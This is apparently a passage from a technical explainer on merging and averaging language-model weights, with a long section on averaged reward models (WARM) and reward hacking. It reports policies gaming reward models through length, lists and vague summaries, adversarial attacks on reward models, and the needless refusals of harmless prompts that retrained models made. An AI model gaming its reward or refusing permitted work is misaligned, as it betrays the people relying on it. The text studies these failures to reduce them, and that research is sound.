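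Averaging also comes close to joint training when the runs are short, even with unequal curvatures. Suppose both runs in the example start at θ = 2 with a learning rate of 0.01. The slopes there are 2 and 9, so one step takes the first run to 1.98 and the second to 1.91, which average to 1.945. A step on an even mixture of the data follows the mean slope of 5.5 and also ends at 1.945. After a second step the average is 1.8942 and the mixed run is at 1.8928, because the slopes for the separate runs are now taken at different values of θ. *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for whole networks. When the shares in the average equal the proportions in the data, the two methods agree to first order. They differ in the second-order terms, which in joint training include how a step on one dataset changes the slope on another.

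### Fisher-weighted averaging

The formula for θ_joint suggests a better average, in which each model's value counts in proportion to its curvature. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, apply this to every weight of a network separately. They represent each trained model by a bell curve over the possible values of each weight, centred on the trained value and narrow where a small change would alter the model's predictions. They then look for the weights that are most probable under all the models' curves together. If all the curves are equally wide, the answer is the plain mean. Otherwise the merged value of weight j is

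θ⁽ʲ⁾ = Σ_i λ_i · F_i⁽ʲ⁾ · θ_i⁽ʲ⁾ / Σ_i λ_i · F_i⁽ʲ⁾

where λ_i is the share that the developer assigns to model i and F_i⁽ʲ⁾ is that model's Fisher information for the weight. To estimate it, the developer takes the slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over training inputs and over answers drawn from the model's own predictions. At a well-trained optimum it approximates the curvature of the loss. With values of 1 and 9, the formula returns 0.9, the same as joint training.

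Matena and Raffel tested Fisher weighting on BERT, using five public fine-tuned versions for each of three classification tasks. It beat the plain mean on all three and did about as well as a prediction ensemble. Fisher weighting needs a gradient for each example, so it takes roughly as much computation as training on the examples used. In one of their cases, merging and testing took about 1/6 of the computation of fine-tuning, compared with 1/275 for a plain mean. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that an estimate requiring less computation, which uses the correct answers from the data instead of sampled ones, worked better for merging.

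The method ignores interactions between weights. A complete Fisher matrix would include them, but its number of entries is the square of the number of weights, about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights. Ignoring the interactions can hurt the merged model. Suppose a network has two weights, low loss on A requires their sum to be 2, and low loss on B requires them to be equal. Both runs start at (1, −1). The run on A ends at (2, 0), and the run on B ends at (0, 0). Their average, (1, 0), has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, so it makes only half of each correction. Fisher weighting gives the same result because each weight, taken alone, has the same curvature in both runs.

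Joint training ends at (1, 1), which meets both requirements. Adding the two weight changes, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), to the starting point also gives (1, 1). But if both runs had learned the first requirement, adding their changes would have applied the correction twice, giving a sum of 4. It is therefore better to average models when the data versions train the same behaviour, and to add their weight changes when the datasets train separate skills.

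### Small changes and separate domains

A new filter, a new batch of annotations or a slightly different mixture leaves most training examples unchanged, so the two runs should follow similar slopes and end close together, with similar curvatures. If 5% of the examples differ, both the distance and the difference in curvature should be about a twentieth of what they would be for entirely different data. The extra loss scales with the square of each, so it should be about 1/160,000 as large. This is a prediction of the parabola model, not a measurement on language models. In practice, the seed and the order of the examples also push runs apart, and they may account for most of the distance when the data change is small.

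Datasets from separate domains, such as law and programming, share far fewer examples or none. Runs on them are likely to end further apart and with different curvatures, so a plain average departs more from joint training. The runs will change some weights in opposite directions, a conflict that TIES tries to resolve. Other weights will matter in only one domain, and averaging shrinks useful changes to them for no benefit.

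The number of changed examples is only a rough guide. Meta's strict coding filter did harm mainly by removing hard problems, and a few unsafe examples may matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Small changes can also contradict each other, for example if one batch of annotators prefers short answers and the next prefers long ones. An average of models trained on each batch is then likely to be a compromise. A single model trained on both batches also has to compromise, unless something in the prompts lets it learn when each length is appropriate.

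### Branch-Train-Merge

One of the papers that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites for its averaging is probably *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), by Li, Gururangan and colleagues, an early test of averaging across domains. The team pre-trained a language model on a mixture of text, made eight copies, and trained each copy on one domain, such as court opinions or web text. The training budget matched that of a single model trained on all eight domains. The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the mean perplexity over the eight domains was:

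| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all domains | 14.2 |
| Plain mean of the eight specialists | 18.0 |
| Most relevant specialist for each domain | 13.8 |
| Weighted mean, with separate shares for each domain | 13.4 |
| Prediction ensemble | 13.0 |

The plain mean was clearly worse than joint training. The weighted mean was better, but its weights came from an estimate of how closely the text in question resembled each specialist's domain. Its score of 13.4 therefore comes from eight different averages, one per domain, rather than from a single model that could handle every kind of request.

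Shared training was essential here too. When the specialists had only their random starting weights in common, averaging them produced perplexities in the thousands. Averages worked best when the shared phase used about 60% to 70% of the total computation. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), a successor, averages the specialists' attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, but keeps their feedforward layers as separate modules. It adds a router to choose among the modules, then trains the whole model further.

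### Splitting one dataset at random

In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) split data that would normally go into one training run. They wanted to prevent a side effect of supervised fine-tuning, in which scores on knowledge and reasoning tests first rise and then fall as a model trains on more instructions. To find a cause, they divided a dataset into ten parts, trained on nine in turn and used the tenth for validation. At first, the loss fell equally on the training and validation data. Late in training, it fell almost 20 times as much on the training data, so the model was mostly learning peculiarities of the examples. Filtering out low-quality examples or mixing in pre-training text did not stop the later fall in test scores.

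The team then randomly split 326,154 instruction examples into four parts, trained a copy of Llama 2 7B on each, mostly using LoRA, and averaged the four models equally. They also averaged models that were each trained on all the data but with different hyperparameters. The table shows scores on four of their nine benchmarks and the mean across all nine.

| Benchmark | One run on all data | Average across hyperparameters | Average across four data parts |
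|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.50 | 19.03 | 20.62 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 49.74 | 50.24 | 50.43 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 17.68 | 14.02 | 18.29 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 25.83 | 25.95 | 29.13 |
| Mean of nine | 32.9 | 32.6 | 34.5 |

The average of the four models trained on different parts of the data beat the single run on all nine benchmarks. Fu and colleagues argue that the four models learn the same general skills but different peculiarities, which averaging weakens. Their analysis of errors on general knowledge questions fits this account. Of the questions that at least one model missed, all four missed 48.7%, while each model was the only one to miss 3.3% to 4.8%. The averaged model answered most of the questions that only one model had missed.

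Each of the four models also trained for only a quarter as many steps as the single run. The benchmark comparison doesn't include a single model trained on one part of the data, so some of the gain may come from stopping before the decline. The average across hyperparameters had no such advantage, because its models trained on all the data. Its low mean comes largely from HumanEval, where it scored 3.66 points below the single run, a difference of six problems out of 164. On Vicuna-bench, a test of open-ended instructions, the average across hyperparameters scored 7.48, against 6.60 for the average across data parts and 6.26 for the single run.

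Grouping the examples by topic instead of splitting them at random brought no clear benefit. Fisher weighting also brought no clear benefit, and it scored below the plain mean on seven of the nine benchmarks. The parabola model predicts the Fisher weighting result. Random parts of the same dataset should have nearly equal curvature, so the weighting has little to correct and adds some estimation error.

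Li and colleagues had found the opposite about random splits. An ensemble of eight 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on random parts had a perplexity of 18.9 over sixteen domains, worse than the 16.3 of one jointly trained model, while domain specialists reached 14.6. They speculate that models trained on random parts make correlated errors. Their models were also still acquiring basic knowledge of language, so training on less data probably weakened each one. Llama 2 already had that knowledge, and about 81,500 instructions may have been enough to turn it into an assistant. The advantage became unreliable with much less data. When Fu and colleagues split a set of only 1,000 examples, the general knowledge score was 0.45 points lower than with a single run.

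### Adding skills to an existing assistant

Developers often have a finished assistant and a new dataset for a skill it lacks. In *Merge to Learn*, Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to add such a skill, again using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fully fine-tuned an assistant on 275,464 general examples. Their new datasets covered scientific literature (61,349 examples), refusing unsafe requests (66,161) and programming (156,526).

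The first method continues training the assistant on the new data alone. The second retrains the base model on the general and new data together. The third trains a specialist from the base model on the new data alone, then adds a scaled version of its weight change to the assistant:

θ_final = θ_assistant + ω · (θ_specialist − θ_base)

This is task arithmetic rather than averaging, because the assistant keeps its full weight change. For science, the team tried five variants of each method and chose the best by validation score.

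| Method | General skills | Science | Training steps for all variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.9 | none |
| Continued training | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Retraining | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Adding the weight change | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

Merging matched retraining's science score, lost 3.5 points on general skills, and used about 4% as many training steps. Most of that saving comes from the search over variants, because retraining needs a new run for every data mixture, while merging can reuse one specialist for any number of values of ω. By the same count, a single retraining run on all the general and science data takes about 2,630 steps, 5.5 times as many as training the specialist, so a developer who already knows the right mixture saves much less.

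The team also tested a true average, in which the assistant's weight change shrinks as the specialist's share grows. It often did well on the new skill but consistently damaged general performance, as the two-weight example suggests. When there is no validation data, the team recommends setting ω to the number of new examples divided by the number of general ones, which gives 0.22 for science.

Adding all three skills at once exposed a weakness. The last column below shows the share of harmless prompts superficially resembling dangerous ones that each model answered.

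| Method | General | Science | Programming | Safety | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued training | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Adding three weight changes | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The merged model avoided most of the needless refusals that the other two methods caused, but it scored 1.2 points lower than the original assistant on science and 7.7 points higher on programming. Retraining gained 11.4 points on science and 20.3 on programming. For a team that needs all three skills to be as strong as possible, these results favour retraining.

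### Merging reinforcement-learning specialists

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence merged much larger specialists for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. The team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from one checkpoint, one each for web search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while admitting ignorance when necessary.

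In the routed parts of the network, the team used RAM instead of a plain mean. RAM averages a weight only over the specialists that changed it by more than 10⁻⁵. If one specialist changes a weight by 0.01 and the other four leave it alone, a plain mean gives a change of 0.002 and RAM gives 0.01. If all five change it by 0.01, both methods give 0.01, so neither counts the shared change five times.

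Every token passes through the attention layers, so all five specialists change them. For these layers and some shared modules, the team used ISO-merger, which breaks each weight matrix into a set of directions and the strengths with which it stretches inputs along them. The method keeps the original strengths and combines the specialists' changes of direction. To check how much this leaves out, the team rebuilt each specialist from its own directions and the original strengths. The rebuilt version typically missed only 1.4% of the size of the specialist's weight change.

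| Benchmark | Starting checkpoint | Relevant specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking customer service (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Expert-level questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 45.15 | 58.73 | 59.32 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Factual recall (Omniscience), accuracy | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
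| Factual recall (Omniscience), avoiding false answers | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | no specialist | 46.1 |

The merged model kept about two thirds of the specialist's gain in banking and nine tenths of the gain on expert-level questions. It outscored the specialist on each of the other benchmarks that had one, especially in avoiding false answers. It also improved on command-line tasks, which had no specialist. Office work and search both involve long sequences of tool calls, so some of what one specialist learned could plausibly help with another's tasks.

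These results are better than those Morrison and colleagues obtained with three skills, but the model, the training method and the merging algorithm all differ, so the reason is unclear. The published scores compare the merged model with its starting point and its specialists, but not with a model trained on all five kinds of task together. Merging took a few minutes, and the team then trained the merged model on another 330 billion tokens of demonstrations to fix its remaining weaknesses.

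### Using averages to choose a data mixture

Wang, Tian and colleagues used averaging to plan a joint training run, rather than to replace it. They studied mid-training, a phase between pre-training and post-training in which developers train models on carefully selected data. In a first test, they trained one model on 25 billion tokens of mathematics and another on 25 billion tokens of code. They averaged the two models in proportions from 10:90 to 90:10, and trained nine more models on data mixed in the same proportions. The averaged and trained models scored differently, but their scores rose and fell together as the proportions changed.

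For the full method, the team trained four specialists from the same starting model, one each on mathematics, code, instruction examples, and web and other text, with about 5 billion tokens each. They tested 40 averages that combined the specialists in different shares, fitted a statistical model to predict how other combinations would score, and used the best shares as proportions for the real training data. The specialists needed 20 billion tokens in all, while ten trial runs of 200 billion tokens each would have needed 2 trillion.

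To check the predictions, they ran full training on 12 mixtures. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.92 overall, where 1 means an identical order, but only 0.72 for language understanding. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the chosen mixture averaged 58.4 points, compared with 57.9 for a mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand and 54.2 for one proportional to the amount of available text. A repeated run might reverse the half-point lead over manual tuning, but the method reached that level with far less computation.

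The same approach could help in post-training, where teams also compare many mixtures, but MergeMix did not test it there. MergeMix trained its specialists briefly and at a constant learning rate to keep them in the range where averaging weights resembles mixing data. Rankings based on fully trained specialists might be less accurate.

### When to retrain on the combined data

Averaging is the practical choice when the models already exist or the developer can't get the original training data, a common problem with openly released assistants. Separate runs are also easier to schedule, because the machines training different models don't need to exchange updates. Li and colleagues got 33% more updates per second this way when training their largest models.

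Retraining is more attractive when the data recipe is settled and one run is enough. It is also safer when the datasets train very different skills or when the new skill depends on an old one. For their small models, the K2 Team found that a coding specialist did better when it started from a model already trained on mathematics. Specialists trained in parallel can't build on one another this way.

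A third option is to train only on the newer data. If version B corrects wrong answers in version A, averaging the two models equally keeps part of what the model trained on A learned from those mistakes, and training on both versions together keeps the wrong answers in the data. Training on B alone avoids both problems. Averaging makes more sense when each version contains good examples that the other lacks, or when the developer can't tell which version is better.

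### Tracing a behaviour to its data

Averaging can make it harder to find out which data caused a behaviour. In *Merge to Learn*, adding only the safety change lowered the science score from 27.8 to 25.6, and adding only the programming change lowered it to 24.9. If the two losses had added up, adding both changes would have lowered it to 22.7. The actual score was 18.8, so almost half of the loss came from combining the changes and can't be explained by either specialist's training data alone.

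Overlap between data versions can also hide the source of a fault. If three of four equally weighted models trained on the same faulty examples, leaving out one of the three lowers the share of affected models only from 75% to 67%. The fault may persist, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the removed version was sound. Even a successful test identifies only a whole data version, so finding the faulty examples within it takes further experiments.

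Training separate models makes it easy to withdraw a dataset, because the developer can recompute the average without the model trained on it. Li and colleagues point out that this completely removes the data's influence only if the shared starting model never trained on that data. In a pipeline with several stages, the developer also has to repeat any training done after averaging.

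## Averaging reward models

The policy changes with every update of reinforcement learning, so the reward model has to score answers that differ more and more from those in the fixed set of comparisons it was trained on. The comparisons are also unreliable. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, point out in *WARM* that the annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. They proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM) to address both problems.

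### How a policy exploits its reward model

Reinforcement learning can turn a small scoring error into a large change in behaviour. If a reward model slightly overrates long summaries, they earn more reward on average, each update makes them more likely, and the policy may end up writing summaries far longer than any that the annotators compared. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the quality it was meant to measure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score improves throughout training while human-judged quality improves for a time and then often declines.

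Developers usually slow this down with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With p(y) for the probability of an answer y under the current policy and p₀(y) for its probability at the start, training maximises the mean of

r(x, y) − α · log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

over the policy's own answers. The mean of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty limits the damage from scoring errors, but it also limits what the policy can learn from correct scores.

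Reward models with similar test accuracy can still prefer different outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for summaries. At 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models had a mean accuracy of 71.4% on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

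Newer reward models are still easy to mislead. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit a weakness. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. On an attack called hedge stripping, which presumably removes cautious wording, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

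### Building an averaged reward model

WARM averages several runs on the same preference data:

1. Fine-tune a language model on good answers, give it a new output layer that produces a single score, and train that layer alone.
2. Start several reward-model runs from there, each with its own order of examples and slightly different hyperparameters.
3. If more variety is useful, start the runs from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run.
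4. Average the final weights in equal shares.

Training the output layer first helps avoid the separate basins that Juneja and colleagues found in BERT. All WARM runs start with the same trained output layer, even if their other weights come from different checkpoints. Ramé and colleagues checked pairs of finished reward models and found them linearly mode connected.

The team drew the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, and set dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, to 5% or 10%. They kept these ranges narrow so that the resulting models would be close enough to each other to average. Each run took 10,000 steps with 128 comparisons per step. The optional starting points came from steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 of supervised fine-tuning, because much earlier checkpoints would have made far less accurate reward models. Averaging checkpoints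 from a single reward-model run gave worse results.

For the main experiments, the team trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on summaries unlike the training data. They averaged models from the top of this ranking, so an average of six used the six most accurate. Adding models in this order gave better averages than adding them in random order. The team suggested that the greedy recipe might do better still, but did not test it.

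An averaged reward model saves the most computation during reinforcement learning, when it scores every answer the policy writes. Training a policy for 3,500 steps with 128 answers per step takes 448,000 scores. A prediction ensemble of six reward models would need about 2.7 million. The developer has to train all six models in either case.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar and mislabelled pairs

The experiments used Reddit posts, with summaries written by versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labelled the better summary in each pair in place of human raters. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, a much smaller member of the same family. To test them under distribution shift, the team collected 92,000 pairs of summaries from several PaLM-XS models, some only pre-trained and others fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning.

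For the plotted pairs of reward models, accuracy on these unfamiliar summaries was always between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging two models raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the gain was larger when the runs differed more. The averaged models scored almost the same as ensembles of the same models, as expected from the first-order argument for averaging.

Ramé and colleagues then swapped the labels of 25% of the training pairs and trained again. This time, the averaged model and the ensemble performed differently. The table compares the two methods, giving approximate accuracies for one pair of runs and their combinations.

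| Comparisons | Accuracy | Averaged model against ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Much lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89–90% | Slightly lower |
| Held-out pairs of familiar summaries | 77–78% | Equal or slightly higher |
| Unfamiliar summaries | 71–72% | Higher |

In the first row, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. The averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble. Over many pairs of runs, the difference ranged from the ensemble scoring about six points higher, on the swapped labels, to the averaged model scoring about two points higher. The averaged model's benefit on unfamiliar summaries was therefore small, and it made up for little of the accuracy lost to the swapped labels.

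### Choosing summaries and training a policy

In a best-of-N test, a fixed policy generates N answers to each prompt and the reward model selects one, as in Meta's rejection sampling. Ramé and colleagues used two policies, one based on PaLM that generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and one based on T5 that generated 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. They evaluated the selected summaries with scores from a larger reward model, PaLM-XS, and with direct comparisons by PaLM-L.

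The larger reward model scored summaries chosen by an average of two models higher than those chosen by an ensemble of the same two or by either model alone. Summaries chosen by an average of six scored higher still. PaLM-L rated summaries chosen by WARM above randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of cases. Single reward models also beat random choice easily, but no other method won more than half its comparisons against the average of six.

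Best-of-N is a mild test, because choosing among a policy's existing answers cannot take it very far from its starting point. The KL divergence is approximately

log N − (N − 1) / N

which is 1.2 for 8 summaries and 5.9 for 1,000. In the reinforcement-learning experiments it reached the hundreds. Results in the best-of-N test kept improving as N grew, whereas every reward model eventually led to reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

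The team trained PaLM-XS policies with each kind of reward model. The larger reward model's scores rose at first and later collapsed. With WARM, they peaked higher and collapsed later. An ensemble of two did clearly worse than an average of two, and the policy trained with it began to exploit the reward early.

The policy trained for 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models beat the supervised starting model in 99.8% of comparisons. It won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. PaLM-L judged both sets of comparisons. The second figure is more informative because all the policies beat the starting model.

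Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak quality. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models kept the peak from rising, since they were the least accurate on unfamiliar summaries. A longer delay is still useful to a developer who can't tell exactly when quality begins to fall. It also allows a weaker penalty on movement, and the best α was lower for WARM than for a single reward model.

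The difference between policies seems large compared with the difference in accuracy between reward models. Part of the reason may be that the 92,000 test pairs come from other models, while a policy in training concentrates on answers its reward model overrates. An error that affects few test pairs can therefore affect most of the policy's eventual output.

### Why rarely learned features fade

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified two-layer network to explain the results on swapped labels. The first layer detects features of an answer, and the second sets how much each feature counts towards the score. Suppose each run learns a particular feature with probability p. Let f be 1 if a run learns the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In a run that hasn't learned it, the first layer doesn't detect the feature and the second gives it no weight.

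The feature's contribution to a run's score is the product of the two layers, f · f · s, where s is its strength. This equals f · s, because f is either 0 or 1. An ensemble averages these contributions, so with many runs the result approaches

p · s

A weight average takes the mean of each layer before multiplying. Each mean approaches p times its full value, so the contribution approaches

p · p · s = p² · s

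With p = 0.2, the feature keeps 20% of its strength in an ensemble but only 4% in a weight average. With p = 1, it keeps all of its strength in both. The team adds that in a weight average of networks with L layers, the feature keeps p^L of its strength, which is 0.8% for three layers and p = 0.2.

These limits assume a very large number of runs. With M runs, the expected factor for the weight average is

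p² + p · (1 − p) / M

because the share of runs that happen to learn the feature varies around p. For s = 1, this gives:

| Combination | Feature with p = 0.2 | Feature with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of any size | 0.20 | 1 |
| Average of two runs | 0.12 | 1 |
| Average of six runs | 0.07 | 1 |
| Average of very many runs | 0.04 | 1 |

The calculation gives a plausible reason why averaging reduces memorisation. To fit a swapped label, a run has to learn some accidental property of that pair, such as an unusual word. Different runs learn different accidental properties, so p is low for each property and averaging nearly removes its effect.

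Weight averaging favours features that the runs share, whether or not those features are correct. It weakens a correct feature that few runs learn as much as an equally rare incorrect one. Suppose only one run in five learns to notice when a summary reverses who did what to whom. The ensemble keeps a fifth of this ability, and an average of many runs' weights keeps a twenty-fifth.

A bias that every run learns keeps its full strength after averaging, and it can gain influence relative to other features. Suppose all runs reward length and half of them also reward accuracy, with equal strength. Length then counts twice as much as accuracy in an ensemble, and four times as much in a weight average of many runs. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a reliance on length if every reward model had it.

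The simplified network exaggerates the effect for reward models that share a long pre-training, because the weights of such models rarely differ by as much as 0 and 1. Suppose both layers already have a weight of 1 for a feature, and a fifth of the runs raise both weights to 1.1. The ensemble's factor is then 1.042 and the weight average's is 1.0404, which is almost the same. Squaring matters mostly for features that the starting model lacks. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

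The team also argues that an averaged reward model is smoother, so small changes to an answer change its score less. Sudden jumps in reward make reinforcement learning unstable, so smoothness could explain why WARM's advantage over an ensemble was larger in policy training than in accuracy. The argument relies on earlier theory about reward functions, and the policy experiments cannot separate the effect of smoothness from that of reduced memorisation.

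### How independent was the judge?

PaLM-L both labelled the training comparisons and judged the finished policies. If it favoured some style of summary, the reward models would have learned to reward that style, the policies would have learned to produce it, and PaLM-L would have counted it as an improvement. The 79.4% win rate therefore measures how well a policy matched PaLM-L's preferences. Ramé and colleagues justify this choice with earlier research in which AI labels matched human preferences about as well as human labels match each other.

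Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and again with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. This gives a reason to worry about overlap in training data, because an evaluator trained on the same data can share the errors that a policy has learned to exploit.

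A further experiment in *WARM* used the PaLM-XS reward model instead of PaLM-L to label the training data. The same model also scored the results, so labelling and evaluation still overlapped. WARM again beat single models and an ensemble of two in best-of-N selection. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of PaLM-L, but it doesn't show which responses people would have preferred.

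The comparison with ensembles is also narrow. To save computation, the team used ensembles of only two reward models, while its best averages contained six. WARM won the fair comparison, in which both methods used two models, but we don't know how an ensemble of six would have compared with an average of six. Another alternative is a larger single reward model. PaLM-XS reached 80.1% accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries, about four points more than the small reward models, but the team used it as an evaluator and not to train a policy.

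Randomly swapped labels are also easier to average away than the mistakes people make. A random swap has no pattern, so different runs have to memorise different details to fit it. Tired annotators are more likely to judge by simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. Every run can learn that pattern, and averaging does not protect against it. The test with 25% swapped labels is therefore weak evidence of how averaging would handle an equally large share of consistent human mistakes.

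### Errors that all reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much protection variety can provide. They compared ensembles of five reward models whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members came from separate pre-training runs. When the reward models with 3 billion parameters chose among sampled summaries, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones at these rates:

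| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pre-training seeds | 90.0% |

Different fine-tuning seeds provided less than half of the available gain. Weight averaging can't easily obtain the rest, because models from separate pre-training runs don't have their units in the same order. WARM's different learning rates and starting checkpoints may add more variety than seeds alone, but every run still inherits whatever the shared pre-trained model failed to learn.

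Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. A policy trained to be helpful came to format about 50% of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared, in order, with the original post. A policy trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain an error. In each case the individual reward models led to the same change as the ensemble.

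Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the policy's answers and the training data. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to score borderline cases differently, and a conservative ensemble score is useful there. Far from the data, the models may all extrapolate the same pattern. For example, if slightly longer summaries won slightly more often, every model may give a very long summary a very high score.

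Weight averaging has the same problem, and the p² calculation doesn't suggest a way to avoid it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that averaging reward models did not stop training from amplifying a bias they all shared. A developer who suspects such a bias needs to use different preference data or check the policy's behaviour directly, for example by tracking the length and format of its answers during training.

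### Comparisons with other methods

Unlike a single averaged model, an ensemble can give a lower score when its members disagree, either by taking their lowest score or by subtracting a penalty that grows with the spread of their scores. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the simple mean usually did about as well as these cautious rules.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used WARM and several ensembles as baselines for their own method, which penalises the policy when the size of the signals passing through its last layer changes unusually. They found that such changes accompany reward hacking. They trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. The table shows each baseline's percentage win rate against the new method, counting ties as half a win. The first two columns cover prompts about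 helpfulness and harmlessness, and the third covers general instructions from AlpacaFarm.

| Training method | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 15.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 26.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 33.5 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 |
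| Ensemble, penalty for disagreement | 25.5 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 |
| WARM | 27.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 |

WARM beat the single reward model and the mean ensemble in all four columns. This agrees with the results of Ramé and colleagues, though the judge and most of the tasks were different. WARM did better than each of the two cautious ensembles in two columns and worse in the other two. Disagreement between reward models seems to have been more useful here than in the experiments with T5.

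The ordinary KL penalty is perhaps the most important baseline, because it needs only one reward model. It did much better than WARM on harmlessness, much worse on summaries and about the same on the rest. A developer can also combine the two, as Ramé and colleagues did.

All these figures compare the methods indirectly, because Miao and colleagues tested each one only against their own method. A method may happen to do unusually well or badly in that comparison. This is unlikely to explain the large gap between WARM and a single reward model without a penalty, but it could explain gaps of two or three points.

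Researchers have also looked for ways to keep some disagreement between reward scores while using fewer computing resources. One approach, a baseline in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), gives a single network several output layers and uses the lowest of their scores to temper the reward. These layers share almost all of their computation, but they probably share many errors too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of output layers. LoRA ensembles need little extra memory, though each adapter requires its own pass through the network.

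### Averaged reward models since 2025

Google DeepMind has continued to use averaged reward models to train its open models. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement-learning phase used an improved version of WARM, with averaged reward models trained on human feedback. It also used rewards from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The code and mathematics rewards don't depend on a learned model of human preferences, so averaging has a smaller role. Averaged reward models remain relevant for qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which no program can check.

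Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers addresses distribution shift more directly than averaging does. Meta did this in each of its six rounds for Llama 3, and also averaged reward models. New comparisons can reveal a new habit, such as excessive length, if annotators object to it, but collecting them takes time and money in every round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that research had not yet systematically examined how reward hacking develops over repeated rounds. Averaging can't replace new comparisons, but it may let a policy train longer before it needs them.

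Meta also includes reward models trained on different versions of the data, which the experiments in *WARM* did not. Ramé and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which each reward model learns from a different group of annotators. The p² calculation suggests a risk. If one model in five learns a preference that only its group holds, an ensemble gives that preference a fifth of its strength, and a weight average gives it only a twenty-fifth. This helps if the preference is a mistake, but if it reflects a legitimate need, such as simpler wording for people learning the language, weight averaging will largely remove it.

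## Averaging policies after preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers also average policies, the models that write the answers. For example, Meta averaged DPO models for Llama 3, and the Bielik team averaged checkpoints from a preference-training run. Training has to change a policy enough to alter its behavior, but not so much that the policy exploits errors in the reward. Averaging affects this balance because the average of several weight changes is usually smaller than each individual change.

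### How averaging shrinks a weight change

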